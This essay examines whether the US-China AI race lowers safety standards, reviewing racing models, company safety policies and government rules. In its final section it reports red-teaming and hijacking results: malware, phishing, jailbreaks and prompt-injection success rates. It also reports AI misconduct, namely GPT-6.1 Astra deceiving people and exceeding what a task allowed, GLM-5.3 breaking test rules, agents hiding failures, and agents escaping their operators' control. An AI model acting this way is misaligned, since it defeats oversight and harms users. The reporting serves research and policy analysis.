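A state can sometimes clearly gain an advantage by accepting more risk. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if they lost contact with Washington. He knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, use this case to show how a state can trade shared safety for military advantage. They accept that the most advantageous design may sometimes also be the safest in some respects, but think real trade-offs are common enough to be worth studying.

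Their model adds time by letting the race run over several rounds. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may move up a level each round. It can wait, or it can deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. The same version becomes less dangerous as a state learns more, and at the top level it carries no danger. Waiting can therefore make deployment safer, but the state may lose in the meantime. A disaster reduces each side's utility by 1, and losing reduces a state's utility by e, which again stands for enmity and is always less than 1.

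The laggard's behavior depends on its enmity, meaning how much it hates to lose, and on how well its weaker technology works. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting safety, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and its weaker technology could still win, the laggard deploys at the limit of its knowledge. In that case, catching up lowers the danger, because the laggard can get the same power from a version it understands better. The leader may also rush to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

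Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are far behind give up, those who are level can hope to win honestly, and those who are slightly too far behind can win only by cheating. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a closer race is always more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because no team learns anything by waiting.

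The danger of China's lag of roughly four to nine months probably depends on what the two sides are competing for. A hacking model that is a few months old may be good enough for an attack, and that is when a hostile laggard gambles. In the contest for customers, a laggard has less to lose by waiting. By the same reasoning, American chip controls would reduce the danger if they left China too far behind to have a chance, but increase it if they left China frustrated and still capable. Stafford and colleagues warn against focusing mainly on the size of the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer.

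In the model, safety research can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, there is a 21% chance of disaster each time a state deploys the most powerful version it can. Both states therefore hold back, and if they later draw level, they deploy only a weaker version. If safety research lowers that chance to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. This is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it. Further improvements do make the race safer, so the result is an argument against small improvements to very dangerous weapons more than against safety research in general.

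States in a race may take risks even if they themselves suffer most from their own failures. When Stafford and colleagues change their model so that a disaster harms only the state that caused it, they get similar results. They mention that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military rushed to adopt new aircraft. The United States suffered nearly all of that harm itself and accepted it because losing the war would have been worse.

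### Would either side notice if the other stopped?

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that a pause would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why such an agreement is so hard to reach.

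In one model, two firms advance at the same fixed pace until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development may also trigger a disaster that ends all profits, and the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where a little more progress, against a rival that has stopped, would raise a firm's profits by a percentage no greater than the added chance of disaster. Beyond that point, a firm that sees its rival stop will want to stop too, so either firm can end the race by stopping first.

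This reasoning is weaker when news of the danger spreads slowly. If one firm stops, it falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If that takes long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes. They may still stop, but their incentives don't guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other might be irrational and never stop racing. With little trust, the firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

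Better monitoring can make matters worse at moderate levels of trust. If it takes a long time to detect that a rival has stopped, it's dangerous to keep racing until the rival has proved that it will stop, so two firms may prefer to stop together on an agreed date. Faster detection makes waiting for proof less dangerous, and then each firm would rather let the other stop first. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average. The firms race until disaster if detecting a stop takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units on average. They can stop together if detection is slower than that, or one after the other if it is faster.

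The example is extreme, but it implies that a little more transparency isn't always better than none. Under an agreement between the United States and China, inspectors who report too slowly could give each side a reason to wait for the other. Real leaders may not reason this far ahead, so experiments with human players are a useful check on the theory.

### Racing or keeping pace with safety

Firms can also slow down without stopping for good. In a second model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed whenever they like, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. If both firms keep pace with safety research, a strategy the paper calls pacing, they run no risk but grow more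 slowly.

In the simplest case, the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever technology is ahead of safety. Let α be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. The firms can't sustain pacing if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), because both gain more from the extra growth than they lose from the danger. Racing isn't stable if λ is above (1 − g)α, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two values, the firms may end up either racing or pacing.

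With α = 2, β = 1 and safety moving at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would make the firms slow down. Faster safety research helps here because firms that wait for it give up less growth. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, small safety improvements could backfire because they made it less dangerous to deploy a risky version immediately. The effect of safety research therefore depends partly on whether it reduces the growth firms lose by waiting or the danger of deploying immediately.

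In the middle range, a small difference in expectations can also decide the outcome. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing too. If the rival is willing to slow down as well, the same choice leads to a safe outcome that both firms prefer. The leader's decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether it expects its rival to slow down.

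Hidden models make it harder for a firm to believe that its rival is pacing. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can then build a lead equal to the release delay multiplied by the difference in their speeds. If the danger is moderate, firms keep pacing only when the delay is short enough. This delay is a real problem because both American and Chinese developers may have better models than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators follow their internal progress, as the research group METR does.

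In both of their models, Fudenberg and Koh treat the players as companies that care only about profit. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but it's unclear whether governments would be more or less cautious than companies. A government has far more than profits to lose in a disaster, which should make it more cautious, but it may also care much more than a company does about who comes first.

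### How much of the speed comes from the contest

A company might move too fast because it wants to beat its rivals, or because other people bear most of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

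Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total danger over the whole period before a laboratory would accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of only 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for getting the benefits a month later. A racing laboratory requires about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 makes up for the later benefits, and another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 arises because a month's delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize.

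The contest and laboratories' disregard for some of the danger they create multiply each other, so the contest's share of the problem depends on which is removed first. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates puts three times as much weight on every gain from speed, including a better chance of winning. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If laboratories instead start by counting all of the danger they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

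The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose that speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for laboratories to race this fast, not whether they are doing so. If the probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, no contest is strong enough to produce the assumed speed, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives only 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the probability under full-speed development should be higher than a general estimate. That is reasonable, but it leaves the true number unknown, and the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

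Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all of them. If one laboratory slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Extra safety work also loses some of its effect, because laboratories respond by racing faster. If all three raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that covers safety audits but not speed.

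In this model, if every laboratory published all its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Chinese companies' open-weight releases fall well short of that, because they come after a delay and a company can publish a model's weights while keeping its training methods secret. Gan leaves out what happens when foreign rivals read the published findings.

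The three laboratories in this model compete within one country, with no Chinese rival, and their competition alone produces the whole difference between 18 and 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. So even if China dropped out of the race, competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still push safety standards down.

The two-country example treats each country as a single decision-maker, which hides the different interests within it. In the United States, the government writes the rules, companies build the models, and investors want a return. The executives who choose the pace may gain a great deal from winning, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Washington could impose a common rule on its own companies without China's consent, although they might then lose ground to Chinese ones. An agreement between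 the two governments to slow down would do little for safety unless each also restrained the companies racing inside its own borders.

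## Have companies and governments lowered safety standards because of the race?

Game theory shows how a race could lower safety standards. To find out whether the US-China race has done so, we need evidence from experiments on how people behave under competition and from the decisions companies and governments have made.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.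 Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

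Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han published their hypotheses, a practice called preregistration that stops researchers from choosing their questions to fit the answers. They predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that each player's taste for risk would influence the choice. Both predictions failed. There was practically no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and a separate test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict the choices. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing the first results. Players in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regression results support this reading.)

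The findings that gave the paper its title are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes. In the main regressions, which covered 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about twice as high if the other player had just done so. This was the strongest pattern, but even here the evidence depends on the method. In the type of model that the researchers had preregistered, the p-value was 0.057, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect.)

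The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. In one version of the analysis, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out each player's first-round choice, the p-value rose to 0.113. In simpler versions, which assume that a lead has the same effect whatever the players did in the previous round, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

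The game's rules may also explain some of this, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe for the extra points at no risk. A real developer that is far behind still takes a risk, since a badly tested model can cause harm whether or not its developer wins.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about the United States and China. The players were individuals acting as companies for a few minutes, they saw each other's choices after every round, and a setback hurt only the player who had it. Governments decide through ministries and parliaments, often can't tell how carefully a rival is testing its models, and may leave others to bear much of the harm. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks in a race than outside one. It does make it more plausible that carelessness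 spreads by imitation, which can be checked against real decisions.

### What would count as proof

A convincing case that the race lowered safety standards would show that a standard fell after a rival acted, and that no other explanation is as good. To attribute the change to the US-China race in particular, the case would also have to show that the rival was in the other country, because American companies also race one another.

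*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, a safety index from the Future of Life Institute gave no company better than a D for its preparations against the most extreme risks. Grey and Segerie list race dynamics among the pressures that make every AI risk worse. But standards may always have been this low, so a single year's grades can't show a decline, let alone its cause.

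### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to have matching safeguards ready if a model became dangerous enough in some respect, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development until they were.

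On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It also moved some of its strictest future safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it may not follow alone. These included security strong enough to keep foreign states from stealing a model's weights.

That lowered a standard, but by less than it may seem. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic kept all the safeguards it was already using. They also point out that the promise had always been conditional. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from strict ones that it could loosen if its rivals were careless. The blogger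 thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the change as giving up on hard barriers to releasing a model, but thought it was more honest to say so than to break the commitments silently later.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, since a RAND report had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

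Competition was also a reason Anthropic lowered its standard. An Anthropic executive told Time that it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation, according to Firstpost. But Anthropic was responding to what it expected rivals to do, and did not point to any particular move by one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the company's fear that careful developers will stop while careless ones carry on, and then says that this situation "has not yet arisen".

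Most of this pressure seems to have come from inside the United States. Anthropic's explanation never mentions China, and its closest competitors are American. A company worried mainly about China would also have a strong reason to keep its promise to protect against theft by foreign states. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". China may also have mattered indirectly. Anthropic complained that Washington had come to put AI competitiveness ahead of safety, and American politicians usually mean competition with China when they talk about competitiveness. If talk of the race made regulation less likely, and the lack of regulation made Anthropic unwilling to promise to pause alone, then the rivalry with China contributed even if Chinese companies did nothing to cause it.

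The new policy also ties caution to the size of Anthropic's lead, much as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic would delay development as needed if it had a model that could do the work of large teams of top researchers, and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. The delay would end once it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was under control, or once it no longer had a significant lead. If competitors were close behind, it would promise to wait only if all of them had strong safeguards. A single competitor without them, American or Chinese, would therefore release Anthropic from the promise, although the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

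### Exceptions for rivals and less frequent tests

OpenAI has a similar exception. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with highly dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But in April 2025 it wrote in the framework that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

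A clause like this allows a company to lower its standards, but doesn't show that it has done so. OpenAI could arguably have used its clause in the summer of 2026, because by then anyone could download GLM-5.2, which had strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards. Instead, OpenAI made its own requirements stricter a few weeks later.

Companies' testing less often or protecting against fewer threats is better documented. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the longest interval it allowed between full assessments of a model's dangerous abilities, from three months of improvements to six. In May 2025, the same month it first put its security standard for more dangerous models into force, it announced that the standard would no longer cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign government.

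Both changes lowered a formal standard, but little evidence links them to a rival. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led its staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It justified the insider exception by arguing that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking a model than by stealing it. These reasons are plausible, but they would also be convenient for a company in a hurry, and outsiders can't tell whether the reasons or the hurry mattered more.

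Critics have accused OpenAI of putting speed ahead of safety and publishing its safety reports late. In April 2025, 12 of its former employees argued in a court brief that a planned corporate restructuring would encourage the company to cut even more corners. They were worried about pressure from investors rather than competition with China.

### OpenAI slows down

Some decisions put safety ahead of speed. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI defines these as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Its framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the company slowed its work on Astra until those safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*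 (2026).

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused one stage of training on its next models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It moved risky work into more isolated computer systems, and a significant amount of that work had not restarted by August 18. New monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

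Kimi K3 had come out only three weeks before the Astra announcement. If Chinese progress were the main influence on OpenAI's standards, the company should have become less careful in those weeks, but it slowed down. However, OpenAI's own models had also broken into Hugging Face's servers that July, and the shock may have outweighed competitive pressure that would have shown at a quieter time. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all of the training and testing in which models used tools, so some of the new caution made up for gaps it had left while moving faster.

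On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had scored poorly on tests for misalignment. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what a task allowed (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The timing was awkward for OpenAI, because its annual developer conference was the next day (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*).

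OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a leading company keeping a standard under competitive pressure, but the sacrifice may have been small. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so customers still had a new model to use. Gangwar (2026) called the pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.1 Astra was mainly supposed to be better at handling tasks without human help, and a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a poor product for that purpose, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it as well as a safety one. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted and whose main danger was to other people.

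Nobody outside OpenAI could have made it keep the standard. Under the company's framework, its leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. Jackson credits OpenAI for canceling the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI has promised to work for international agreement on when and how AI development should slow or stop.

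None of these cases shows a company lowering a standard because a Chinese competitor had moved first. Anthropic's change comes closest to showing an effect of competition in general, because the company gave competition as one of its reasons. The OpenAI decisions show that a leading company can withstand a delay of weeks or the cancellation of a model, at least when it has others to sell, but they don't show that it could withstand stopping for a year.

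### The argument that each country deregulates because of the other

Governments can also lower standards by repealing safety rules or not passing them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes a bargain that Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to get ahead of its rival and plans to deal with the dangers after it has won. If both countries do this, each can use the other's lack of rules as an excuse, and both end up less safe.

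Relaxing safety rules to stay ahead makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers down, and faster development makes the country more secure. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. He argues against a lasting lead by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentages are a poor measure of the lead, but measuring it in months supports much the same conclusion. If an American company gained a few weeks by skipping safety tests, Chinese companies would probably still match its model within about a year. A few weeks would matter much more if the first very powerful system could quickly build its own successor.

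Abiri is less convincing on whether safety rules slow developers down. Most of the research he relies on is about environmental rules in other industries, where well-designed standards led companies such as carmakers to develop better technology. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 is more relevant, and its safeguards did delay frontier research. However, a two-week pause and some extra computing power are worth accepting if they prevent another break-in, and that is the best argument for strong rules.

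American politicians have used China as an argument against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. That May, the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without the ban, but the ban never became law. Companies made the same argument. In March 2025, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

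This shows that people used the race to argue for weaker rules, but not that the race was why they wanted them. Companies have reason to dislike 50 different sets of state rules, with or without China. The argument is also older than the current race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. But the argument can still persuade lawmakers, whatever the motives of the people who make it. In January 2025, the Trump administration revoked the previous president's safety requirements, saying they threatened American technological leadership. This is the clearest case here of a government lowering a standard and giving competition as the reason, though Trump's general dislike of regulation could explain it just as well.

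For China, Abiri's main evidence is a set of rules for generative AI from July 2023. An earlier draft would have required every service to get a license before launch and made companies guarantee that their models' output was true. The final rules dropped both demands but kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and the requirement to respect "core socialist values". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

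That is a real loosening, but it has other good explanations. No developer could have promised that a language model would always tell the truth, so the draft might have failed even without foreign competition. Beijing also wanted its own AI industry to grow. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about China is circumstantial, because officials there don't debate such choices in public. He quotes Chinese leaders describing AI as a contest between great powers, and a Chinese ambassador accusing "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. But no official in those quotations says that China must drop a safety rule because America has dropped one. The title's claim that the loosening is mutual is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

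### What the two governments did in 2026

The fear of losing does not always lead to looser rules. In June 2026, even as Chinese models improved, President Trump took a step toward more oversight. He issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

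The review soon became less voluntary in practice. Tech Brew described it as very different from the hands-off approach at the start of Trump's term. Meta came under pressure to submit its models, and Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", which suggests that the review was a burden. An analysis in Lawfare later called the result a de facto licensing system. The government tightened its control while American companies were competing hard for customers and many were preparing to sell shares to the public.

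So pressure from the race did not stop Washington from slowing its own companies. But rivalry can also lead to tighter rules about who may use a model, which are different from rules about how safe it must be. That same month, the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company withdrew them from everyone. A government racing against China might well want models that are secret and secure without caring much whether they are safe for ordinary users.

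American states and the European Union also introduced binding rules during the race. According to Anthropic, measures including laws in California and New York and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act now require leading developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements. These rules mostly require companies to have and describe a safety plan, so they are weaker than a ban on releasing a dangerous model. But a company can no longer abandon its framework entirely just because a rival has none.

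China has also been adding to its rules. In July 2026 a research center under its industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a national safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026). The center said existing frameworks were not good enough. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 specific risks. Automated attacks and human reviewers will test whether a model leaks data, makes things up or can be jailbroken.

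This doesn't fit the idea of a government removing its safety rules to win a race, but so far it is only a plan for a test. A benchmark makes models safer only if a poor score has consequences, and the notice was a call for help building the test that set no minimum score for release. None of the six headings is specifically about helping people hack computers or make biological weapons, although the 31 risks might include these. In China, "content safety" also usually includes political censorship, so a model could score well under that heading and still be dangerous.

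On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That promise is easy to make, and China could still write a weak law, so the draft and final versions will be better evidence. If Beijing removes strict requirements between the two versions, as it did in 2023, and officials cite an American release or a repealed American rule as the reason, that would be good evidence that China lowers its standards because of the race. If the strict requirements survive while American models stay ahead, the argument that the race leads both countries to deregulate will be much weaker.

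## How secure are American and Chinese models?

If the race has weakened safety work more in one country than in the other, that country's models should do worse when outsiders attack them. Evaluators mainly test whether a model resists hijacking, which protects its user, and whether it refuses to help with crimes, which protects other people. Since 2025, the leading Chinese models have improved far more consistently at resisting hijacking than at refusing to help with crimes.

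### DeepSeek in 2025

The usual baseline is a September 2025 CAISI study that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details.

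When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and politics, got similar results in late 2025 with a less formal test. Its testers used a well-known trick to get dangerous instructions about drugs, explosives and a biological weapon from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in about five minutes. OpenAI had blocked the trick long before, and it closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. A handful of conversations is too few to establish a failure rate, but the testers used DeepSeek's own website, where any filters the company had should have been running, so the weakness was not limited to copies that people run themselves.

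### Refusing dangerous requests

By the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, looked much safer, but simple attacks could bypass its refusals. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for the safety research organization FAR.AI with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request they made plainly, but complied 98% to 100% of the time in every field when they used any of three simple attacks.

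The quickest attack took about 15 minutes and reused, unchanged, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less useful, but V4 Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The study shows that V4 Pro's safeguards were weak, but it didn't run the same attacks on an American model, so it doesn't show how they compare with other models' safeguards.

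Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Its biology safeguards were weaker. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results measure the model's willingness to help more than the usefulness of its answers.

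GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. It refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (research that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends). The results probably differ because of how the requests were worded, since GLM-5.2 also never refused CAISI's hacking tasks when they looked like ordinary technical work. A safeguard that depends on users admitting to bad intentions will stop few people other than careless criminals.

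### Hacking ability without refusals

A model's failure to refuse harmful tasks matters more as it gets better at them. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the simulated company network described earlier, where a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful American models did so in six and seven. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

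Kimi K3 was therefore a much weaker attacker, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The test can't show how well American safeguards would have worked, because the institutes switched off the American models' system-level filters to measure their full ability. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 finished the attack once, which shows that it could take over a small, badly protected network without further human help if someone first gave it access.

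Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was a record for an openly available model in Irregular's tests. The model refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

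Other measurements put GLM-5.3 closer to the American frontier. CAISI's parent agency estimated that it lagged by about four months. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. It also reported that fairly simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its account needs more checking than Irregular's.

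Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 broke the rules of a test. After being told not to reproduce computer code from memory, it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Reuters had already counted at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models were deceptive, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. But Reuters found no evidence that any of those agents had escaped their operators' control on their own, as agents at American companies had.

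### Every model can be hijacked

In its simulated office, CAISI tried to hijack each model with the most effective of 31 public attacks, and none of the attempts on GLM-5.2 succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. A model may therefore get a perfect score against published attacks only because its developer trained it to recognize them.

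Human attackers are an even harder test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent both do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

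The most and least secure models were both American. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was in between, at 4.8%. Even 0.5% is a serious risk for an agent that reads messages from strangers. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 different messages would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

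Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. More capable models were not reliably more secure. The researchers concluded that the model family and the way a company trains it matter more than capability, which is also a reason to distrust averages for a whole country.

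These percentages do not predict how often real attacks succeed. Contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually can't, and they chose which models to spend time on. Several developers of the tested models also helped design the scenarios and write the paper. But the organizers hid the models' names, and similar numbers of people attacked most of the models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that every model failed and that some failed much more often than others.

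### Comparing open-weight models with each other

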